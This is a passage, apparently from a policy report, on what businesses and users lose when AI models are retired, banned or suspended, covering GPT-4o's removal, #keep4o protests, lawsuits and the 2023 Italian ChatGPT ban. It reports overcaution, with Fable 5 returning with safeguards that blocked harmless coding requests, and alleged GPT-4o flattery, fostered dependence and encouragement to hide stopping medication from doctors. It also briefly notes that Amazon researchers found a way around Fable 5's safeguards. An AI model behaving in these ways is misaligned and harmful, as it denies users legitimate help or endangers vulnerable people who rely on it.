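On 15 June, three days after the order, Anthropic took two more models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, off its API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that it had told customers on 14 April, which gave them 62 days to prepare. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, in turn warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using the old models would fail, and listed replacements.

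Notice periods vary a good deal, even at the same developer:

| Model | Customers told | API access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
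| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (suspension) | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | none |

Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page now promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. An earlier version promised at least six months. In October, a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum about the short notice for GPT-4o, which was about half of the promised six months.

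Businesses that use a model through another company may get less notice before it is retired. The *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a cloud host, sets the first notice at 14 days before retirement. Anthropic warns customers of cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply to them and not to rely on an email from Anthropic.

None of these promises protects a business from a government order. Anthropic lists Fable 5 for retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027, but that date applies only to Anthropic's own decisions.

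### What notice saves

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's product earns a margin of $8,000 a day and has depended on one model for a year. Switching to another model takes five days if everyone hurries. Rewriting and retesting cost $60,000, and rushing adds $15,000 in overtime and outside help.

With two months' notice, the company does the work while the old model is still running, and pays $60,000. After a sudden order it also loses five days of margin and pays for the rush:

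loss = 5 × 8,000 + 60,000 + 15,000 = $115,000

So advance notice saves the company $55,000, slightly less than half the total. The remaining $60,000 is the cost of changing models, which the company pays with or without notice.

The company could also wait for the old model to come back. Waiting costs $8,000 a day, which is cheaper than moving if the suspension lasts 14 days or less. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A company that expected a short outage as a result might well have waited. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, so waiting would have cost about $152,000. Moving immediately would have been cheaper in this example, but nobody could have known that at the time.

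Waiting wouldn't have avoided all the testing, either, because Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards that blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Advance notice also lets a business compare the old model with the new one. OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to both and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. After a sudden shutdown, the business can't run new tests on the old model. It can still make a rough comparison if it saved earlier requests and answers. Otherwise, it may learn about the differences from its customers.

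### What notice doesn't save

Retuning is usually the largest remaining cost. Developers adjust the instructions they give a model, called prompts, until it reliably produces what they need. A prompt that makes one model return a clean table may make another add a paragraph of explanation, which the program receiving the output can't read. Someone has to find these failures and rewrite the prompts, and two months' warning doesn't reduce that work.

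Businesses sometimes have to change their software as well. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's recommended replacement for Opus 4, returns an error if a program sets the temperature to anything but the default. A company following the recommendation therefore had to find and remove any such setting, then check whether its results were still consistent enough.

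Businesses also have to repeat their validation when a model is replaced. A hospital that has checked one model's summaries against its doctors' own notes knows how often that model makes mistakes, but it has to check the replacement's summaries to learn how often the new one does. Advance notice lets the hospital do this while the old model still works, but the doctors spend the same hours on it.

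Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples, such as ten thousand of its past support replies. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model underneath them, so a company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it on 14 January 2027. The company can keep its examples, but it can't use the same service to train a replacement on them after 6 January, when OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs from existing customers.

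## Working out what dependent users lose

People who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT got practically no notice the first time they lost it and 15 days the second time. Some had built their work around it, and others described it as a friend. Losses like these don't appear in any company's accounts, and most of the evidence about them comes from what people posted online while protesting.

### Two removals from ChatGPT

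Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to the day it stopped being ChatGPT's default model. Only ChatGPT's first model had also been the default for that long.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Protests began within hours, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers. This may have taught people that enough protest can reverse a withdrawal.

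In September OpenAI began to limit what subscribers could use GPT-4o for. It announced on 2 September that it might send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o to talk about a divorce might get the next answer from another model. This was a kind of throttling, and it affected the emotional conversations that attached users cared about most.

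OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had the warmth and creative abilities its users had asked for. It credited their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Users kept their old conversations, but these continued with newer models.

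On 17 February OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o that matched the one in the chat app, from the API. Older, dated versions remained, but the newest of these is from November 2024, and Wu points out that OpenAI had not published a dated copy of the later version. After February, a determined user could still reach GPT-4o through the API, but not the exact version they had been talking to.

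OpenAI chose the retirement date itself and gave commercial and technical reasons, so this was not a penalty. People were already suing the company over GPT-4o, and it may have been glad to stop offering the model, but it didn't mention the lawsuits in its announcement.

### How many people were affected

OpenAI published a percentage but no head count. Others calculated the widely repeated figure of 800,000 people by taking 0.1 percent of 800 million users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, the daily number would be lower. But some people probably used GPT-4o only on certain days, so more people would have used it at least occasionally than on any single day.

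The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option.

Neither number measures how many people depended on the model. Someone who picked GPT-4o out of habit and someone who talked to it every night for comfort count equally.

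### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked what it was about. Around 13 percent showed reliance on GPT-4o for work and around 27 percent showed attachment to it as a companion; each figure includes the 6 percent that showed both. More than half the posts fitted none of the researchers' ten categories.

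People who used the model for work had losses like those of a small business. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Users had spent months learning which instructions produced good results and had to start again with GPT-5.

Attached users had often given their companion a name. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted never getting to say goodbye, and a third credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. A user on a team account, which didn't get GPT-4o back, mourned a companion called Solace. Some speakers of other languages reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had felt the model was like a close friend and "cried all morning" after losing it.

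Many people were also angry that OpenAI had decided for them. Lai used word lists to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that protested in terms of rights, such as consent or a say in how the service is run. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the others. The language of grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned lost choice. Users can apparently resent losing the choice without being attached to the model.

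Of the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6 percent) made rights-based protests. Among the 41 posts that mentioned the removal of choice in milder terms, the share was no higher than in the rest of the sample. Lai treats the higher share among the forceful posts as only suggestive. Part of the link may also come from word choice, since someone who complains that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to claiming a right.

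A sample like this can show that certain losses exist and how people describe them, but not how common they are, because people who were indifferent or preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Multiplying 800,000 users by 27 percent to get 216,000 people who lost a companion would be meaningless, because the 27 percent is a share of protest posts, and the average account wrote nearly four of them. Lai also kept posts from organisations and automated accounts. People writing for an audience may exaggerate, and nine days of posts can't show whether anyone was still grieving in October.

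### Eight months of protest

Wu's study covers August 2025 to March 2026 and includes 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting was highest around the February retirement, above the August peak. Two weeks' notice therefore didn't prevent a large protest, although by then the movement had had six months to organise and its members knew the model might not come back again.

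Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify by theme. The most common theme, at 15.3 percent, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with GPT-4o came next, at 14.9 percent. Only 2.3 percent were mainly about switching to something else, and almost 23 percent fitted no theme.

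About 40 percent of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
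| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Nearly half the posts contained a demand. In 46.3 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and in 42.1 percent they wanted to keep GPT-4o or get it back. In about a fifth, they wanted OpenAI to stop changing how the model behaved, for example by rerouting conversations, and in a similar share they wanted more control over which model they used. Users asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 311 posts, about 1 percent of those with a demand. Few protesters seem to have thought of their loss as something to claim money for. Some may have cancelled their subscriptions instead, which Wu did not measure.

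The larger sample still consists of people who chose to use a protest hashtag, and the average account posted almost ten times. Wu also records the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their real ones.

The sorting is uncertain too. Wu checked the reasons on 200 posts by comparing one person's decisions with the majority verdict of five AI models. Agreement on the six main reasons was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect. Wu had not finished the same checks for themes and demands, so the small gap between the top two themes is weak evidence of a real difference.

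### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages for each conversation. The researchers ran every script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated judge, itself a language model, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these three:

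| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be chance, but those in the other two rows probably aren't. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger and somewhat worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. The gap in crisis scores was widest in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, where GPT-4o fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-4o scored higher on advice in the conversation about panic attacks, with 9.68 against 7.64.

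This doesn't prove the protesters wrong. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, but OpenAI moved GPT-4o's users to other models. They also told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference people had noticed. Average empathy scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to stand out. The scoring tool belongs to a company founded by the first author, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

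Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o felt more empathetic because its replies varied more, so users remembered a few unusually moving ones. But in their own results, o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's. They answer that few ordinary users chatted with o4-mini, which may be true, but their explanation is still an untested guess.

Even a perfect test of empathy would measure only part of the loss. The user who missed Rui wasn't asking for another model with the same average score. Similarly, a patient whose therapist retires loses something even if the next therapist is just as kind, because the new one wasn't there for the last two years.

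### Earlier grief over Replika and Soulmate

People had mourned AI companions before. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai summarises research by Ciriello and colleagues in which users experienced this as their companion's death, although the app was still running. Soulmate, another companion app, shut down that year. Jaime Banks found that some of its users described the closure as a death and others as a deletion or a departure. Those who thought of their companion as something they could move tried to recreate it on another service.

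The comparison makes it less likely that the grief over GPT-4o was just a performance for social media. It also shows that a company can cause this kind of loss without withdrawing a model, by changing its behaviour enough. Unlike Replika and Soulmate, ChatGPT was a general-purpose product, so a developer or regulator can't assume that a model has no dependent users just because it wasn't sold as a companion.

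GPT-4o's defenders rarely wrote about moving their companion elsewhere. Lai thinks this is because they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. A simpler explanation may be that people who had successfully moved had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

Friends and relatives may not take such a loss seriously. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes it as disenfranchised grief, which is grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. In 3,563 posts in Wu's sample, people objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, or to similar slights. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon."

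*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments* also argues that losing a model is unusually hard because it happens without warning and to everyone at once. The point about warning fits August 2025 better than February 2026, when users had two weeks to say goodbye. Losing the model together may even have helped some people, since they could find thousands of others who understood.

### Whether the attachment was itself a harm

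On one reading, these users lost something valuable: company, comfort and a way of working that suited them, which a replacement could not supply on its first day. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users whose relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. If attachment to GPT-4o grew in the same way, users had spent months building a relationship they couldn't transfer to another model.

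Others think the attachment was part of the problem. GPT-4o had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear, and in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If flattery created the attachment, losing the model may have been good for some of the people who protested.

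The most serious support for this view comes from lawsuits, whose claims remain unproven. On 3 February 2026, ten days before the retirement, a California judge combined 12 suits against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, describes the suits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. The plaintiffs who asked to combine the cases allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent, citing its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to affirm whatever users felt.

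Five of the first eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of them, the families accuse OpenAI of aiding or encouraging suicide.

The February order settled only where and how the cases would proceed. It paused them until a judge was assigned to run them together. In May, The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still listed basic questions as open, including whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a service, and if the court agrees, product liability law may not apply.

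In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, claims that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 a judge found that a state-court suit by his mother's estate was not enough reason to dismiss the federal one. The judge did not decide whether the claim about ChatGPT was true.

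More suits followed on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The attorneys general allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o planned how she would stop taking her anti-seizure medicine over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking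 and noted that it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

The Wan allegations are hard to reconcile with Keeman and Keeman's results, in which GPT-4o was the most cautious of the three models about advice. Both could be accurate, because a script of ten messages can't reproduce weeks of conversation with a model that remembers what the user has told it and tends to agree.

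The suits come from people whose relatives died and the #keep4o protest posts from people who felt comforted, so the two are biased in opposite directions. Neither shows what GPT-4o did for a typical attached user. Finding that out would require following a representative group of users from before the removal until months afterwards, which none of these studies did.

Both readings may be right about different people, or even about the same person. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a model should count the distress as a harm because people suffer it either way. If the attachment was harmful, ending it is also a benefit, so not everything users say they miss should be treated as a loss.

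The harm an attachment causes also doesn't justify ending it overnight. Doctors often reduce a sedative gradually, even when the patient should never have started taking it, and notice or continued access for existing users might similarly soften the loss of a model. But both measures keep the model running. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's retirement 14 days before Wan died, so if her parents' allegations are true, the notice period that let attached users prepare also left her using a model that was endangering her.

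Taking the model away immediately might not have protected her either, since she could have asked another one. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents describe a conversation about suicide that their son had with ChatGPT on 30 March 2026, more than six weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app.

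## Measuring outsiders' losses from past bans and outages

Few of the businesses that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 published a figure for their losses. Economists can still estimate such losses by comparing people who lost a tool with similar people who kept it. This comparison was possible in spring 2023, when ChatGPT went offline in Italy for four weeks but stayed available in the rest of Europe.

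### Comparing people inside and outside a ban

Suppose Italian translators finish 40 pages each in the week before a ban and 34 in the week after. The ban may not explain all six missing pages, because the second week might also be the one before Easter. Austrian translators, who kept the tool, went from 40 pages to 38. Easter therefore probably accounts for two of the missing pages, and the ban for four:

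effect = (34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 pages

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the ban the Italians would have slowed down as much as the Austrians did. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can run the same comparison on an earlier week with no ban. If the Italians seem to lose pages then too, something other than the ban is causing the gap.

The estimate can still be too low or too high. Some Italians will get around the ban, which makes the average loss smaller than the loss of those who were cut off. Austrians may also take over work that the Italians can't finish. The method then counts that work as lost, although it only moved across the border.

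An outage usually affects every country at once, so researchers compare it with other days rather than with other countries. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* looks at 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. It compares trading in each share during an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This removes differences between shares and between times of day, but not the effect of news that broke during an outage.

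### Why Italy lost ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order on 30 March temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March.

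Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that no press report had suggested a ban was coming. The case is useful for research because people had no time to prepare.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and ordered several changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

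The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, listed alleged violations that included failing to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, training models without first identifying a legal basis, and failing to run the campaign as ordered.

The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under EU rules, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case instead of deciding it nine months later. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) describes the ruling as based almost entirely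 on this procedural point, so it doesn't clear OpenAI of the alleged violations.

OpenAI's complaint about the fine also roughly indicates its own loss from the ban. It called the fine "nearly twenty times the revenue we made in Italy during the relevant period", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach* reported, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000. OpenAI didn't define the period in that statement, but four weeks offline probably cost it less than a million euros in Italian sales.

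### What happened to programmers' output

The best-known result about the ban is that Italian programmers' output fell by half. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, after comparing GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.

The result applies only to releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download, and only to the roughly 4,600 users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these users published a release. In the first two working days after the ban, the Italian users' daily chance of publishing one fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other users. Releases returned to normal over the next three working days, and the researchers' other measures of activity showed no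 significant change.

In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later count as less experienced.

| GitHub users | Average chance of any output in a day | Effect of the ban | Average chance of closing an issue in a day | Effect of the ban |
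|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points | 1.4% | −0.45 points |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points | 0.9% | −0.17 points |
| More experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points | 2.0% | −0.77 points |

Italians as a whole became about a third less likely to close an issue (an entry on a project's list of bugs and tasks) on a given day, but this result falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers correct for testing many outcomes.

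The effect on total output is too small to tell apart from chance. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 9 percent, so a large immediate drop in the share of programmers producing something each day is unlikely. The figure doesn't measure whether those who did produce something produced less.

Less experienced users seem to have done better without ChatGPT. Their output rose and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, though only the second result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. These users may also have worked longer, since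 their measured working time on GitHub rose by about 16 percent.

The results for experienced users depend on how the researchers made the comparison. When they compared people working on the same project, they found that experienced Italians became about 20 percent less likely to produce output on a given day by one of three definitions, but found no significant change by the other two.

The ban was also easy to get around. Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above the expected level that week on Google's 100-point scale. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly 9 percent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The study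 therefore measures the loss of one chatbot among people who could often still reach it or use another tool.

The study also covers only public projects in the week before Easter. The researchers found no similar pattern in the week before Easter 2022, so the holiday probably doesn't explain the result. But *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that the study can't show what happens beyond the immediate aftermath of a ban.

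### What happened to share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at investors instead. They paired 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from elsewhere in the EU or the UK, in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. In industries whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up, such as professional services and information, Italian companies did about 9 percent worse over the four weeks than expected from the comparison. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones.

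Part of that gap comes from gains abroad. Exposed companies in the rest of Europe did 4.7 percent better than unexposed ones, while exposed Italian companies did about 4 percent worse than other Italian companies. The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole, perhaps because established companies benefited when smaller rivals lost a cheap tool.

Nine percent is also far too much to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6 percent, and a 9 percent fall would equal about 16 months' profit. If the ban did cause the fall, investors must have been worried about something longer-lasting, such as stricter regulation in Italy. The exposed companies hadn't recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but also fits a cause unrelated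 to the ban.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes. Shares in exposed companies didn't fall in the same way when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022. France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT during the ban, which could have affected the comparison companies, but using only British companies for comparison gave similar results. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but a change in share prices still doesn't measure lost work.

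The paper's results about financial analysts are more useful for estimating losses. The researchers compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so changes at the company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast, relative to the foreign group.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on these analysts. It reports that their forecasts also became less accurate and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. Its abstract doesn't mention the 9 percent fall in share prices, so the 2023 working paper is the source to cite for that figure.

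### What happens when ChatGPT goes down by accident

Outages are too short for people to reorganise their work, but they happen often enough for researchers to average over many of them. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research, reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

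The effect was larger for companies with very recent news, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). That makes sense if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news, though SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* notes that the study can't show exactly what they used it for.

Less trading isn't necessarily a loss to society, since an investor who postpones a trade for two hours may lose nothing. Some investors' losses are also other investors' gains. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3 to 5 percent more a year than those that didn't, and uses ChatGPT outages to test whether the AI caused the difference. If an outage takes away that advantage, the funds earn less, but the people trading against them may do better.

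Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, gives more recent evidence on programmers. Wu matches a register of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 with the public records of two blockchains, on which traders run automated programs that profit from small price differences. On Ethereum, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of normal on the day of an eight-hour disruption, was at 66 percent two days later, and rebounded on the third day. The programs already running traded as usual.

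This suggests that an outage delays much of the work rather than preventing it. A team that normally finishes ten tasks a day might finish seven during an outage and thirteen the next day. Someone who looked only at the first day would report a loss of three tasks, although the team finished them a day late.

The blockchain records don't show which traders use AI or which company supplies it, so the effect on traders who depended on a failed model could be larger than the measured effect. These trading programs also have to act within milliseconds, so they can't rely on a language model while they run, the way a customer-service program might.

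People may also keep some of what they learned from a model. Wenbin Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it was down. This suggests that experienced staff would lose less from a short ban than new staff.

### Applying these results to a ban today

The 2023 studies probably understate what some businesses would lose now. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it, and many people used it through a website. Today's models are more capable, and many companies have built them into products that stop working without them. None of the studies of the Italian ban measured that kind of loss.

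Businesses also have more alternatives now, which should reduce their losses. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Google's Bard chatbot during the ban, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google didn't launch it in Europe until July 2023. A company that loses one model today can usually switch to another, but four days of GitHub activity or a few hours of share trading can't measure the cost of switching.

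However, the alternatives can fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down and users reported problems with Gemini, according to Geo News' *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (2026). Researchers could use an event like this to estimate what businesses lose when they can't switch to another model. But Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had problems at the same time, so researchers would need to work out how much of any drop in work that afternoon came from websites being unavailable.

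Losses from the June 2026 suspension are also difficult to measure, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone and left no unaffected country for comparison. Researchers could compare businesses that had moved to Fable 5 with those that had stayed on older models. But businesses that adopt a model within three days of its launch are probably unusual, and three days is very little time to establish how they normally worked with it.

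Someone estimating the cost of a new ban shouldn't multiply any of these percentages by the size of the economy. A better method would be to ask the developer for daily usage by customer and compare heavy users of the model with light users before and after the ban. The comparison should continue for some time after access returns, to count any work people catch up on. It would also need to track customers who switched to another supplier, because their use of the banned model would drop to zero even if their work continued normally.

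Losing a companion may not affect anyone's output, so for dependent users the same comparison would need regular surveys of loneliness or distress instead.

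## Judging whether outsiders' losses add to the pressure on the developer

When a ban costs a hospital or a software company money, that loss puts pressure on the developer only if the developer ends up bearing some of it or cares about its customers' losses for their own sake. Economists and lawyers have long argued about whether punishing the people around a wrongdoer prevents wrongdoing. Most of them had families, villages or companies in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to an AI model.

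### Punishing whoever can prevent the harm

The usual argument for punishing a group is that its members can watch one another. Miceli's *Collective Responsibility* (2013) calls this the main justification for most of the group punishment that survives in modern law. An employer, for example, must pay for injuries its staff cause at work even if it did nothing wrong, because it can train and supervise them and the victim can't. Dillbary and Miceli, in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, list Daryl Levinson's 2003 article "Collective Sanctions" among the works that make this case. They credit this literature with the claims that group members will take precautions beforehand and identify the culprit afterwards.

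In an online exchange with the economist Gary Becker, the judge Richard Posner argued more generally that someone other than the wrongdoer may know enough to prevent the wrong, and that the threat of punishment gives that person a reason to act. Becker (2006), in *On Collective Punishment*, accepted this argument for employers and the parents of young children, but not for party hosts whose guests drive home drunk. A host at a large party can't count everyone's drinks, so punishing hosts would mostly discourage parties.

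An AI developer is in a similar position to the employer because it trains and tests the model and can switch it off. Most of its customers have no more control than the party host does.

A business that uses a model through an API can filter what its own product does, report faults, bargain over contract terms or buy from someone else, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its weights. A person who talks to a chatbot can complain or leave. A few customers have more influence: Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the Pentagon was big enough to demand changes to Anthropic's terms. Very few other customers could have prevented any misconduct.

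The threat of a ban may discourage customers from reporting dangerous flaws in a model, because they could lose their own products if the authorities took the model offline. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5 although it sold access to Claude, but a small firm whose product relied on that one model would have had more to lose.

Users might at least avoid misusing the model themselves, for fear that everyone will lose it. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, explain why this fear can be weak. They imagine a law firm with two partners, John and Elizabeth, who would each lose 80 if a conviction destroyed the firm. Any offence has a 90 percent chance of leading to a conviction.

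If Elizabeth is honest, committing an offence gives John an expected loss of 72, so he won't do it for a gain of 30. If Elizabeth is already breaking the law, the firm will probably collapse anyway. John's own offence then raises his expected loss by only 7.2, from 72 to 79.2, so the gain of 30 makes it worthwhile. A popular chatbot is like a firm with millions of partners. Each user can assume that someone else will misuse it, so the threat of a ban gives users little reason not to misuse it themselves.

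Posner also warned that collective punishment drives people out of the group. If the law executed murderers' relatives, people would avoid forming families, which he considered a serious drawback. Leaving is usually the strongest response available to an AI developer's customers, and it could pass much of their loss on to the developer.

A developer might also care about its customers' losses even if no customers left. Becker considers this kind of concern in discussing the old practice of making children pay their dead parents' debts. The practice might restrain parents who love their children, but it would do little to restrain selfish parents, whose children would suffer even more. An authority that counts on a developer's concern for its users is likewise trusting a company it suspects of carelessness to care about them.

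### An offender hidden in a group

Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, compare group and individual punishment mathematically. In their model, one member of a group has committed an offence, and the authority knows the group but not the person. It can look for a suspect and fine that person, or it can fine everyone. Fining everyone is certain to reach the offender and saves the cost of an investigation, but it also punishes all the innocent members.

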